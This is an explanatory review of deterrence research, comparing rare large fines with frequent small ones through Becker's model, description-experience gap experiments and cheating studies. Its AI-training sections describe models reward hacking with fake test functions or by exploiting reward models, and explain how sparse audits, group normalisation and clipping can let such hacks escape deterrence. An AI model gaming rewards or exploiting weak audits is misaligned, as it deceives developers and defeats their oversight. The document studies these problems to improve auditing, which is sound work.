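# Do learners that sample consequences underweight rare penalties? Evidence from people and from trained AI systems

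## Rare penalties and the two ways of learning about them

A standing problem in deterrence theory, the study of how penalties change behaviour, is whether a small penalty that always comes works as well as a large one that rarely does. In a 1979 study, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between losing 5 for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Both options lose 5 on average, but only 20% of people took the gamble. The rest chose the certain loss, as if the large loss were more likely than 1 in 1,000. This seems to imply that a fine of 5,000 on one violation in a thousand should deter lawbreaking better than a fine of 5 on every violation, as the psychologist Ido Erev explains in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*.

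That would help anyone who can afford only a few checks. A violation is behaviour that a penalty is meant to prevent, such as theft, an unpaid fare or, in the training of an AI system, an output that earns its reward by a trick. An audit is a check that reveals whether a violation took place. Audits cost money; a tax office, for example, has to pay inspectors. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a laboratory that trains a model to write programs can run a few quick tests on each program, but checking every one thoroughly costs too much. Fining every violation requires a check on every occasion, while fining one in a thousand takes about a thousandth of the checks, and a larger fine costs no more to issue.

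### Becker's model and the cheap solution

The economist Gary Becker traced the standard model of this decision to a parking problem. In the 1960s, he was late for a student's oral examination at Columbia University and weighed the likelihood of a ticket and the size of the penalty against the price of a car park. He decided it was worth parking illegally on the street, and he did not get a ticket. Becker (1992) recalled in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* that, as he walked to the examination room, it occurred to him that the city had probably made a similar calculation when deciding how often to inspect and how much to fine.

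The formal version is in Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of a paper from 1968. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to that person, and the expected utility of the offence is

EU = p · U(Y − F) + (1 − p) · U(Y).

Here p is the probability that the offender has to pay, F is the fine, and Y is the income from the offence, including the monetary value of any satisfaction it brings. The function U turns money into utility. The offender keeps Y − F with probability p and all of Y with probability 1 − p.

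If the offender is risk-neutral, only average money matters, so U(x) = x and the formula p(Y − F) + (1 − p)Y simplifies to Y − pF. The certainty of the penalty, p, and its severity, F, now matter only through their product, which is the expected fine. A violation pays when its gain over the best lawful alternative is larger than pF. A certain fine of 5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fine of 5,000 both amount to an expected fine of 5, so either one deters someone who stands to gain 3 but not someone who stands to gain 8. Two policies with the same expected fine are in this sense economically equivalent, though an offender who likes or dislikes risk will not treat them alike.

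A certain small fine and a rare large one with the same expected value differ greatly in how much they cost to enforce. Suppose an office monitors 100,000 occasions and each check costs 2. Checking every occasion costs 200,000. Checking one in a thousand costs 200, and if the office also multiplies the fine by a thousand, risk-neutral offenders behave as before. In Becker's analysis the higher fine adds no cost to society, because it only moves money from the offender to the state. He therefore concluded that, for risk-neutral offenders, society does best by pushing the probability of punishment p arbitrarily close to zero and raising the fine F to match. He thought the savings on police, judges and juries might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few offenders but punished them so harshly. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse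 to convict when the punishment is very severe.

The same trade appears in recent theory about the oversight of AI systems and other agents. In the numerical examples of *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the best audit probabilities on the reports that need checking fall as the penalty grows. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's reasoning to a pair of models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. They define the solver's deterrence margin as

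I = p · (r_A − r_M) − Ω,

where r_A is the reward for good behaviour, r_M is the reward after an audit has found bad behaviour, and Ω is the extra gain from behaving badly. Good behaviour has the advantage when the margin is positive. This is Becker's condition in other letters, with the gap between the two rewards as the fine. At the game's mixed equilibrium, the point at which neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the auditor checks with probability Ω/(r_A − r_M). Doubling the penalty gap halves the auditing, although Agarwal and colleagues add that training need not settle at that point.

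If anything, the argument for rare, very large fines looks stronger for AI training than for crime, because a fine in training is a number in a program. It doesn't need a jury's approval and can't bankrupt the model.

### Description and experience

Becker said that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge, but his formula takes p as given and doesn't describe how an offender estimates it. Psychologists have found that how people learn about probabilities matters a good deal. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two situations. In a decision from description, people are told the possible outcomes and their probabilities before they choose. In a decision from experience, they are not told the probabilities and can rely only on outcomes they have seen, one at a time.

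Their example is a childhood vaccine. Parents who look it up read that about 1 child in 14,000 has seizures afterwards. The doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen it happen. Parent and doctor can therefore disagree about the risk even though they agree on the facts.

*The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews studies in which people behave as if rare events had more impact than their probabilities warrant when they decide from description, and less when they decide from experience. However, a model-based analysis by Starmer, Cubitt and Kopsacheilis (2022) indicates that people generally overweight rare events even when they learn about them by sampling. "Underweighting" describes choices that look as if the person thought an event less likely than it is, without specifying the cause.

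Kahneman and Tversky's participants were told the odds, but most people who might break a rule are not. A fare dodger, for example, isn't told how often inspectors check a bus and has only a few hundred rides to judge from. According to Erev, once people get feedback on their choices, most of them come to act as if "it won't happen to me", so applying the 1979 result to rare, severe fines may lead to the opposite of the correct conclusion.

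### How a training run meets a penalty

A language model in training learns more like the fare dodger than like someone reading a table of odds, because no one states a probability at any step of the standard training loop. In the basic loop described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model generates answers to a set of prompts, a scoring system gives each answer a reward, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal weights in response.

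Some vocabulary makes the loop precise. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives every possible output a probability. A rollout is one output sampled from it. The aim is to raise the average reward under the current policy, and since nobody can list every possible output, the algorithm estimates that average from rollouts, as Lambert sets out in lecture slides. Policy gradient is the family of methods that makes a rollout more likely when it scores above some baseline and less likely when it scores below. The difference between a rollout's reward and the baseline is its advantage. A common choice of baseline is the mean reward of several rollouts for the same prompt, so that rollout i with reward r_i has the advantage A_i = r_i − r̄. The weights then move in the direction

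g = Σ A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x_i),

in which π(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the policy gives to output y_i on prompt x_i. The gradient term is the change in the weights that would make that output more probable. The advantage decides whether the algorithm follows that direction or reverses it, and how far it goes. Subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it, according to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning.

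Li and colleagues trained models on programming problems where a program could pass by supplying its own fake test function, a form of reward hacking. A program that passes the basic check earns a reward of 3.5, and one that compiles but fails earns 0.5. In the main version, an audit that catches a hack lowers its reward from 3.5 to −2.5, a penalty of 6.

Suppose two of four rollouts are hacks that pass and the other two are honest failures. Without an audit, the rewards are 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 2, and each hack has an advantage of +1.5, so training makes hacking more likely. If the audit checks both hacks, the mean falls to −1 and each hack has an advantage of −1.5, so training makes hacking less likely. If the audit checks only one, the mean is 0.5, the caught hack has an advantage of −3, and the uncaught hack has an advantage of +3, twice what it would have been without an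 audit.

Averaged over many such draws, though, the penalty is the audit probability times the fine, as in Becker's model. A hack audited with probability p earns 3.5 − 6p on average, which is less than an honest failure earns only when p is above one half. With a fine of 300, auditing slightly more than one hack in a hundred is enough. Li and colleagues prove this more generally. They show that for a policy at a given point in training, with advantages computed as reward minus group mean, the expected update depends on the audit scheme only through each hack's audit probability times the change in its reward, which is −pF for a fine of F.

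Other designs attach the fine differently. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, train a policy against a reward model, a second network that scores answers and that the policy can learn to exploit. An unaudited rollout keeps this proxy score. An audited one receives

R = z_g − F · max(0, ρ − τ),

where z_g is the score from a better, "gold" judge, ρ is the amount by which the proxy overrated the answer, and τ is a tolerance. The fine thus grows with the size of the violation. Wang and colleagues then vary p and F while holding pF fixed, and they call the resulting set of policies an equal-expected-penalty line. On that line Becker's model predicts equal deterrence.

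None of this requires the model to think about fines. When Agarwal and colleagues write that an agent has an incentive to do something, they mean only that the training signal makes the behaviour more likely.

### Four ways a rare penalty can fail

On average, the simplest form of policy gradient responds to a rare large fine as a risk-neutral offender would. If violations persist under such a fine, in people or in trained systems, there are four possible causes. These can produce the same observable behavior, so the question for each case below is which cause was responsible.

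The learner may never have encountered the penalty. At a detection rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who commits 100 violations has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never being fined, whatever the size of the fine. Similarly, an AI system never encounters the penalty if the few audits in its training run all happen to miss its hacks. Such a learner may be correctly weighing everything it has experienced. If lack of exposure is the explanation, learners that did encounter the penalty should respond to it in full.

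A learner may also have experienced the penalty, perhaps as often as its probability implies, and still give it too little weight. One proposed mechanism is small-sample reliance, in which a person has a long history to draw on but decides from a few past outcomes, which usually include no penalty. Hertwig and Erev point out that rare events still have too little impact in experiments that show people the result of every option for a hundred rounds, so a shortage of observations cannot be the whole explanation.

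Noise differs from underweighting because a noisy learner still gives the penalty its correct weight on average. If a violation is detected with probability p and fined F, the fine has variance p(1 − p)F². If the expected fine is fixed at c, the variance is c²(1 − p)/p, which grows without limit as p shrinks. For an expected fine of 5, the standard deviation is zero when detection is certain and about 158 when it is 1 in 1,000. In the second case, it takes roughly a thousand violations for the standard error of the average fine to fall to the size of the expected fine. In training, many updates in a row favour the violation, and then a very large one goes against it. Wang and colleagues saw rare large fines produce such extreme negative advantages that a few fined samples dominated each update. Averaging over more samples should reduce the noise, but it would not help a learner that underweights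 rare penalties.

Finally, the update rule may cap the effect of the fine. Many training methods use group normalisation, which divides the advantages for one prompt by the standard deviation of that group's rewards. A huge fine on one rollout inflates both the advantage and the standard deviation, so the two nearly cancel. Li and colleagues show that in a group of K rollouts a normalised advantage can never fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −3.75 for a group of 16. Proximal policy optimisation, another widely used method, limits the size of each step by clipping. Becker's bargain, in which a larger fine makes up for rarer audits, fails once the fine is large enough to reach such a limit. Cutting audits to a tenth and multiplying the fine by ten then reduces the total effect of caught violations on the policy to about a tenth.

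## Choices between a safe option and a rare loss in the laboratory

Obeying a rule usually means giving up something for certain, such as the price of a bus ticket, while breaking it usually brings no penalty but occasionally brings a large one. Psychologists study the same choice without mentioning rules or punishment. A participant chooses between two buttons on a screen. One always loses a few points, and the other usually loses none but occasionally loses far more. The choices depend on how people learn the odds and how they feel about risk, since shame and moral conviction can't explain them. Because the task needs no story, researchers have also been able to give it to language models.

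### Choosing with and without stated odds

In a 2003 study, Greg Barron and Ido Erev asked people to choose between two such buttons 400 times. After each press, participants saw the result for that button but not for the other. Pressing the safe button lost them 3 points. Pressing the risky one lost them 32 points with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing, which made it slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) reports that participants pressed the risky button on 60% of trials.

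That figure alone doesn't prove that people gave the rare loss too little weight. Many people would rather gamble than accept a certain loss, so they would press the risky button even if they judged the odds correctly. Another problem in the same study helps rule out this explanation. Its safe button always lost 9 points, and its risky button lost 10 with a probability of 0.9. Anyone who likes to gamble on losses should press the risky button again, but participants did so on only 37% of trials. The rare outcome in this problem was losing nothing. People avoided the gamble when its rare outcome was good and took it when its rare outcome was bad, as they would if they expected the rare outcome not to happen. Gains followed the same pattern, with people choosing a 1 in 10 chance of winning 32 over a certain 3 only 28% of the time.

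Unlike the people who read about gambles in Kahneman and Tversky's study, Barron and Erev's participants learned from outcomes and chose hundreds of times. To find out which difference mattered, Hertwig and colleagues removed the repeated choices. They gave six problems to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half sampled outcomes for free by pressing two buttons as often as they liked, then made a single choice that counted for money. Twenty-five students in each condition worked on each problem.

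Four of the six problems set a certain amount against a gamble. The percentages below are the shares of students who took the gamble.

| Safe option | Gamble | Rare outcome | After reading the odds | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
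| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |

The problem in the top row most resembles a rare fine, and sampling doubled the share of people who gambled in it. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. It appeared when people chose only once, so it doesn't depend on repeated choices.

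Erev, Ert and colleagues (2016), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, gave participants both a description of the odds and experience of the outcomes. Participants read the odds, then chose 25 times between losing 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They got no feedback for the first five trials. From the sixth trial on, they saw the outcomes of both options after each choice.

Participants chose the certain loss 51% of the time before the feedback began. In the last five trials, they chose the gamble 64% of the time. Erev points out that this change took only a few trials. The shift is modest, and the initial 51% is far below the 80% who chose the certain loss in 1979. But the odds had not changed and participants had read them at the start, so anyone who believed the description had nothing to learn about the probability from a few outcomes.

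### How large the gap is

The 2004 differences were unusually large. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) collected more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 participants in experiments where people sampled first and then chose once. On average, people chose as if they underweighted the rare event 9.7 percentage points more often after sampling than after reading a description. The review also measured the gap by how often choices matched the predictions of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of described gambles, in which rare events get too much weight. The share of choices that matched was 13.4 percentage points lower after sampling than after reading a description.

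These averages mix two kinds of problem. The gap was 20.2 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain amount, and about 7.5 points when they chose between two gambles. One reason for the smaller gap is that both gambles may contain a rare event, so underweighting one offsets underweighting the other. In problems with a certain option, the gap grew as the rare event became rarer. When someone decides whether to pay a fare or risk a fine, paying is a certain option and only the other choice involves a rare event, so the 20.2-point gap is the better guide.

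Individual studies vary widely around these averages. Of the 33 data sets that Wulff and colleagues could score with the first measure, 21 had a gap in the expected direction. In a newer experiment in the supplement to *Mixed Learning Mode*, 48% of choices from description and 43% from experience were consistent with overweighting, a gap of five points.

### Why a small sample usually contains no loss

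The most common explanation of the gap is small-sample reliance. Suppose a person judges the risky option by k past outcomes. These may be the only ones the person has seen, or a few that come to mind from a long history. The person averages them and picks whichever option looks better. If losses occur independently with probability p, each outcome is free of loss with probability 1 − p, and therefore

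P(no loss among k outcomes) = (1 − p)^k.

More than half of all such samples contain no loss when (1 − p)^k > 1/2. Taking logarithms, and remembering that log(1 − p) is negative, gives

k < log(1/2) / log(1 − p).

If a loss has a probability of 0.05, most samples of up to 13 outcomes contain no loss, as Erev notes. The same is true of samples of up to 34 outcomes if the probability is 0.02, and up to 692 if it is 0.001. When the probability p is small, this limit is roughly 0.69/p, so halving the frequency of a penalty roughly doubles the number of outcomes a person can sample and still probably see no penalty.

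To see how small samples can affect deterrence, suppose that a violation saves 1, an audit catches one violation in 20, and the fine is 20. The expected fine is 1, so a risk-neutral offender in Becker's model is indifferent. Now suppose someone decides by recalling five past violations. With probability 0.95^5, or 77%, none of the five led to a fine, so the violation looks free and the person commits it. In the other 23% of cases, at least one of the five led to a fine. The average fine per recalled violation is then at least 4, which exceeds the saving of 1, so the person obeys.

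If the fine doubles to 40, the expected fine is 2, twice what the violation saves, and every risk-neutral offender should stop. The person who recalls five outcomes still commits the violation 77% of the time, because the larger fine affects only samples that include a fine, and the person already obeyed after those. Even a fine of 20,000 would not change this rate. If the authority instead charges 2 for every violation, the expected fine is the same, but every sample averages 2 and the person always obeys. Experimenters have since tested a similar comparison with people who could cheat for money.

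Real people behave less mechanically than this. A learner who sampled eight outcomes would choose the gamble 66% of the time, close to the rate Erev and colleagues observed for the same odds. The match doesn't prove that their participants recalled eight outcomes, because people differ and many combinations of sample size and attitude to risk would give a similar average.

The effect also doesn't fade smoothly as samples grow. With samples of 14 to 19 outcomes, the person in the example finds at least one fine more often than not, and a single fine of 20 makes breaking the rule look like the worse choice. With 21 outcomes, one fine averages slightly less than 1 per violation, so breaking the rule looks better in samples with either no fine or one fine, which make up 72% of all samples. This happens because the binomial distribution, which describes how often a rare event turns up in a fixed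 number of draws, is lopsided. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option with a 1 in 10 event, which should come up twice on average. About 285 people see it exactly twice, 323 more often, and 392 once or never.

### Did people miss the loss or discount it?

The calculation fits both people who never saw the loss and people who saw it but gave it too little weight. Researchers use the term "sampling error" when a person's sample is unrepresentative, for instance because the loss never came up. Better information about past penalties could correct sampling error, but it might do little for someone who has already seen the penalties and acts as if they won't recur.

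Sampling error accounts for much of the 2004 result. The students drew a median of 15 outcomes per problem, about seven from each button. In the problem with the rare loss of 32, twelve of the 25 students who sampled saw the loss less often than its probability implied, and all twelve took the gamble. Of the thirteen who saw it at least as often as expected, six (46%) took the gamble, not far above the 36% among students who read the odds. Most of the difference in this problem therefore came from students who had seen too few losses, although the groups are tiny and some of the thirteen had seen the loss more often than expected, which would have made them too cautious.

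In *Decisions from Experience = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory*, Fox and Hadar (2006) asked whether the apparent underweighting of rare events was a statistical phenomenon rather than a psychological one. As later authors summarise their reanalysis, prospect theory explains the 2004 choices well enough when the true probabilities are replaced with the frequencies each student saw. On this account, people see too few rare events, and may even overweight the ones they do see.

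Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tested whether people underweight rare events even when they see the true frequencies. They first asked each of 121 students in the Boston area a series of questions to find two gambles that the student valued about equally, one with a likely modest prize and one with an unlikely large prize. Some students then chose between written descriptions of the two gambles. Others drew all 100 balls from each of two boxes, one at a time, knowing that they were seeing every ball. They had pencil and paper for a tally, and most kept count. Students chose the riskier gamble 56% of the time from description and 38% of the time from experience. Sampling error can't explain this difference, because the students who drew balls saw every outcome at its true frequency. The rare event was a prize, though, so the experiment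 supports a general tendency to underweight rare events but doesn't directly test rare losses.

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, separated the possible causes more finely. Their 198 participants evaluated gambles presented as decks of cards. One group read the composition of each deck. A second group turned over all 40 cards, knew that these were the whole deck, and could see a record of them on the screen while deciding. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They removed the record to test memory. They stopped telling people that the 40 cards were the whole deck, to test whether people react to not knowing the true odds. Finally, they showed people only 18 cards, so that the sample could not match the deck.

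The overall gap was 9.35 points, close to the average in the meta-analysis. Each change moved choices in the expected direction, but only seeing the rare event too seldom in the sample had a statistically significant effect by itself. The earlier finding that people generally overweight rare events even after sampling comes from a model Cubitt and colleagues fitted to these choices, and it holds for those who saw the true frequencies. In the same model, a small gap remained between people who had read the odds and those who had seen the whole deck but had no record of it, so memory, or people's distrust of their own memory, may play some part. Cubitt and colleagues describe a similar result by Aydogan and Gao from 2020, in which participants drew every ball from an urn and still overweighted rare events, though by less than people who had read the odds.

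The meta-analysis leaves open whether people underweight the rare events they experience. Wulff and colleagues examined trials in which the frequencies people saw were within 10% of the true probabilities. Only six problems had enough such trials for separate analysis, and the gap between choices from description and choices from experience persisted in five of them. This gap can exist even if people overweight rare events in both conditions, provided they do so less after sampling. When Wulff and colleagues reviewed attempts to estimate how people weigh experienced frequencies, 12 analyses found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, and a few others fell in between.

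In the experiments by Barron and Ursino, Cubitt and colleagues, and Aydogan and Gao, people sampled outcomes before deciding, and no one stood to lose money. The evidence for underweighting is stronger when people choose repeatedly and each choice has consequences, as with fare dodging. Barron and Ursino reanalysed the 2003 data using only the participants who had seen the rare event about as often as expected, within one standard deviation. In the problem with a certain loss of 3 and a 1 in 10 chance of losing 32, eleven of the 24 participants met this criterion. They took the gamble on 67% of trials, slightly more often than the whole group. If people had preferred the gamble because they saw too few losses, these participants should have taken it less often.

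Barron and Ursino also report a better-controlled version that Barron and Yechiam ran with 24 students. The safe button always cost 3 points and the risky one cost 20 with a probability of 0.15, so both cost 3 points on average. Participants saw the outcomes of both buttons after each of 100 choices, and all of them saw the same sequence with exactly 15 losses of 20 points, so nobody could miss the penalty by luck or by avoiding the risky button. They pressed the risky button in 74% of all rounds and 80% of the last fifty.

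During those last fifty rounds, participants also estimated the chance that the risky button would cost 20 next time. Their average estimate was 27%, although the loss had come up in about 16% of rounds. They overestimated the chance of the penalty but chose as if it were less likely than it was, and 15 of the 24 individually did both. In a second experiment with 40 students, 400 rounds and new random draws, participants estimated the chance of a 15% event at 22% on average and made the risky choice in 81% of the last 200 rounds.

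The losses were spread unevenly over the 100 rounds, which complicates the result. Ten of the 15 came in the first fifty rounds and five in the last fifty. In the second half, the risky button therefore lost an average of 2 points a round, against 3 for the safe one, and was the better choice. The first half is more informative because the risky button was the worse choice, losing an average of 4 points a round, and the reported averages imply that participants still pressed it about 68% of the time.

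In most rounds, people who gave a higher estimate of how common the loss was were less likely to press the risky button. But a campaign that only persuades people that inspections are common might have little effect, since Barron and Yechiam's participants already overestimated how common the loss was.

### What a loss does to the choices after it

When learners choose repeatedly, the hot stove effect, which Jerker Denrell and James March described in 2001, works against the underweighting of losses. A learner who has a bad experience with an option stops choosing it, and so collects no further evidence that could correct the bad impression. If an option seems better than it is, the learner keeps choosing it and eventually discovers the mistake. Anyone who learns only from the options they choose will therefore tend to avoid an option with variable outcomes, even if it is as good as the alternative.

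A careful learner with a perfect memory faces the same choice, in which a violation saves 1 and carries a 1 in 20 chance of a fine of 20. The learner keeps a running average of the fines per violation and stops for good once it exceeds 1. A fine within the first 19 violations is enough, since 20 divided by 19 or less is more than 1. The chance of this is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%, so at least 62% of such learners give up the violation permanently, even though it breaks even on average. Some of the other 38% stop later.

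When a loss is rare, small samples encourage people to gamble because those who have not met the penalty lately underestimate its probability, while the hot stove effect discourages people who were fined early. When a gain is rare, both effects discourage gambling, because people give up after a run of disappointing outcomes before the prize arrives. The hot stove effect also depends on people not seeing what the option they abandoned would have paid. Barron and Yechiam removed the effect by showing participants the outcomes of both options, and their participants gambled more often than those in the 2003 study. This comparison is only suggestive because the odds and amounts also differed.

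If people stopped worrying about losses only because they forgot them, they should be most cautious just after a loss and less cautious as time passes. Some of the evidence fits this. In the 2004 experiment, the average of the later half of the outcomes a student saw predicted 75% of final choices, while the average of the earlier half predicted 59%. Over Barron and Yechiam's 100 rounds, participants pressed the risky button 77% of the time after a round without a loss but only 56% of the time after a loss. Yet they thought a loss was less likely just after one had occurred. In the last fifty rounds, they put the chance of a loss at 18% straight after a loss and at 28% after a round without one. Barron and Yechiam found the same pattern in a field study of suicide bombings, where people behaved more cautiously immediately after an attack even though they thought the risk had fallen.

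Over a longer stretch, however, the effect of a loss weakens and then recovers. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev reported this pattern in 2015 and called it the wavy recency effect. They looked at experiments in which people chose 100 times between a safe option and a gamble with a rare extreme outcome, and tracked how each rare outcome affected later choices. According to Erev's summary, three trials after the rare outcome people were least likely to make the choice it favoured, and 11 to 16 trials after it they were most likely to. After a rare loss, people are thus especially willing to gamble a few trials later and most cautious more than ten trials later, which is too late a peak for fading memory to explain.

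Wulff and colleagues found that recent outcomes counted for more in sampling experiments only when participants decided for themselves when to stop drawing. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, early and late outcomes mattered equally. This result also doesn't fit an explanation based on forgetting, because the fixed samples were longer on average and should have strained memory more. People who choose when to stop may do so just after a striking outcome, which would make recent outcomes look influential.

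Plonsky and his colleagues explain the wave by a search for patterns. In their model, people look back for trials that resemble the present one, judged by the last few outcomes, and choose whatever worked best then. In Erev's example, the safe option pays 0, and the gamble pays 1 with a probability of 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1. At trial 64, about 44 earlier trials look similar if the last three outcomes contained no loss, but fewer than five do if one of the three was a loss. Someone who relies on so few cases has about a 59% to 60% chance of finding that the gamble did well on average, compared with just under 50% for someone with 44 cases. The sample is small right after a loss because few past trials seem relevant, even if the person remembers them all.

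Researchers also disagree about how many people rely on small samples. If a group takes a gamble on 65% of trials, everyone in it may be relying on small samples. Alternatively, a sizeable minority may be reacting mainly to the latest outcome, which is rarely the loss, while the rest weigh the odds fairly well. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) notes that studies of average choice rates favour the first explanation, while studies of individual decisions favour the second.

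Competitions to predict new data have supported the small-sample account. Erev and colleagues published a baseline model, invited other researchers to submit better ones, and tested the models on new problems. The baseline combines an estimate of each option's expected value with a few small samples of possible outcomes. Of the 25 models submitted, the 12 most accurate were variants of the baseline. Because the baseline also uses expected values, its success doesn't imply that people decide from small samples alone. A model can also predict group averages well without describing any particular person.

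### Is it a mistake to rely on a few outcomes?

The behaviour may not be a bias, because people wouldn't necessarily do better by using all their experience. Looking takes time, and a short look is often enough. Wulff and colleagues found that options looked about twice as different from each other in small samples as in described problems, which makes the choice easier. They also found that people usually chose the option with the better average in what they had seen, doing so in 66% of choices when the sample contained every possible outcome and 89% when an outcome was missing. Such people respond sensibly to their evidence, and it's hard to blame them for a loss they had no way of knowing about.

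A deeper argument for relying on a few past cases is that the world changes. An inspector who was on the morning bus last year may have moved to another route, and old rides are then a poor guide to the next one. Erev offers a thought experiment in which one option repeatedly pays −1, −1, −1 and +2, while the other always pays 0. After 15 trials the changing option has lost an average of 0.4 per trial. Almost anyone would still choose it on trial 16, because the three earlier trials that followed three losses in a row all paid +2, and those trials predict the next payoff better than the average of all 15. If people can't be sure that the odds are fixed, looking for a few similar cases may be reasonable.

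But uncertainty doesn't by itself justify treating a loss as impossible. Suppose someone knows that a fine of 20 exists and considers every probability of being fined, from 0 to 1, equally plausible. After k violations without a fine, they should estimate the chance of a fine next time as 1/(k + 2). After 13 such violations, this is 1 in 15, so the expected fine is about 1.33, which is still more than the 1 that the violation saves. This person should still obey the rule, while someone who concludes from the sample that fines never happen would break it. A person with good reason to think that inspections are very rare could defend a lower estimate, so the result depends on what people believe at the start.

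The stronger reply comes from experiments that left little or no uncertainty about the odds. Participants in the study by Erev and colleagues had read that the loss came 1 time in 20, and their preference still shifted towards the gamble. Barron and Ursino's students had seen every ball in both boxes. However, participants may not have trusted the experimenters, or a habit that serves people well in a changing world may carry over to a laboratory where nothing changes. Erev takes a view close to the second explanation and attributes the errors to oversensitivity to the possibility that the setting is changing. But he also notes that in experiments where the setting does change in response to what people do, they tend to pay too little attention to the change. If relying on small samples were a finely tuned adaptation to changing conditions, people should do better in those experiments.

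## Frequent small fines against rare large fines in cheating experiments

The losses in these button-pressing tasks were not punishments, because nobody had broken a rule. Someone who lies for money may feel guilty or fear exposure, and these feelings could influence the decision more than how the person learned the odds. Several research groups have therefore given people real opportunities to break a rule and compared frequent small fines with rare large ones. Their results conflict, and the details of the experiments suggest why.

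### Lying for money under two inspection policies

*Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct comparison, from four studies with 816 participants in total. Some were students and others came from Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. Participants could repeatedly earn more money by reporting a false result. In the first stage nobody checked the answers, which showed how much each person cheated when cheating was safe. Before the second stage, the researchers told participants that they would check a random sample of answers and fine every false one they found.

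After a first stage in which people could cheat, one group faced frequent checks and small fines, and the other faced rare checks and large fines. The two policies were economically equivalent, but the frequent small fines reduced cheating more in all the experiments. The gap was especially large among people who had cheated a lot in the first stage, according to the American Technion Society's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021), a summary of the research for a general audience.

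Teodorescu and colleagues also varied the conditions in ways that help identify the cause. Frequent small fines had a larger advantage when inspections were rarer, and no advantage when inspections were moderately likely under both policies. The advantage remained when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance, which they had expected to strengthen deterrence.

### What these results imply about the cause

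If people rely on small samples, raising the inspection rate should deter more violations when inspections are rare. The person in the earlier example, who recalls five past violations, finds no fine among them 77% of the time when the chance of a fine is 5%, 59% of the time when it is 10%, and 3% of the time when it is 50%. Raising the inspection rate from 5% to 10% therefore changes about 18 in 100 of this person's decisions, while raising it from 50% to 55% changes about one in 100. This fits the American Technion Society summary, which concludes that when enforcement catches fewer than 10% of violations, a few extra percentage points are enough to reduce violations drastically.

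Two other explanations predict the same pattern, though. When inspections are rarer, more people have never been fined, and they may not know how often inspections happen. Alternatively, some people may enjoy gambling with losses. Rare large fines are the riskier policy, so these people would be more tempted to cheat under them even if they knew the exact odds.

The result at moderate probabilities is more useful for ruling out another explanation, that inspections deter people by reminding them of the rule or making them feel watched. If that were the main reason, more frequent inspections should also reduce cheating at moderate probabilities, unless people were already getting as many reminders as they could respond to.

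Announcing the fine tests whether people cheat under the rare-fine policy because they don't realise how large the fine is. Frequent inspections kept their advantage after the announcement, so ignorance of the amount can't be the whole explanation. The announcement should also have made the fine more prominent. In *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, Erev and Marx (2023) describe a "mere-presentation effect", in which mentioning a rare event leads people to give it more weight. In one example, people estimated the chance that a car wouldn't start because of a fuel fault at 15% on average, but at 23% after seeing a list of possible fuel faults. If announcing a fine has a similar effect, the effect was too weak or too brief to cancel what people learned from experience.

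But participants who knew the size of the fine still didn't know how often inspections happened. Someone who had cheated 20 times without being fined could reasonably conclude that inspections were rare. Announcing the fine therefore doesn't distinguish people who had never been fined from people who had been fined and gave the penalty too little weight.

Teodorescu and colleagues found that the gap between the two policies was larger among the heaviest cheaters, which suggests that people underweight rare fines. Heavy cheaters are the most likely to receive a rare fine. If the chance of a fine is 1 in 20, someone who cheats 10 times has a 60% chance of avoiding every fine, but someone who cheats 60 times has only a 5% chance. If lack of exposure were the main problem, heavy cheaters should soon learn about the penalty, and the gap should be smaller for them. The larger gap is weak evidence,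 however, because people who seldom cheat have little room to improve and would show only a small gap under any explanation. Barron and Yechiam's experiment, in which everyone saw the same 15 losses, is better evidence that people can underweight a penalty they have experienced.

### When people know the odds

Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, reached the opposite conclusion. In her experiment, 139 students at the University of Queensland acted as businesses subject to a regulation. In each of 30 periods, they received a profit and decided whether to pay to comply. Students who didn't pay risked being inspected and fined. All students knew the cost of complying, the probability of inspection and the size of the fine, which changed between periods. At the end, Friesen drew one period at random and paid students according to their decision in it.

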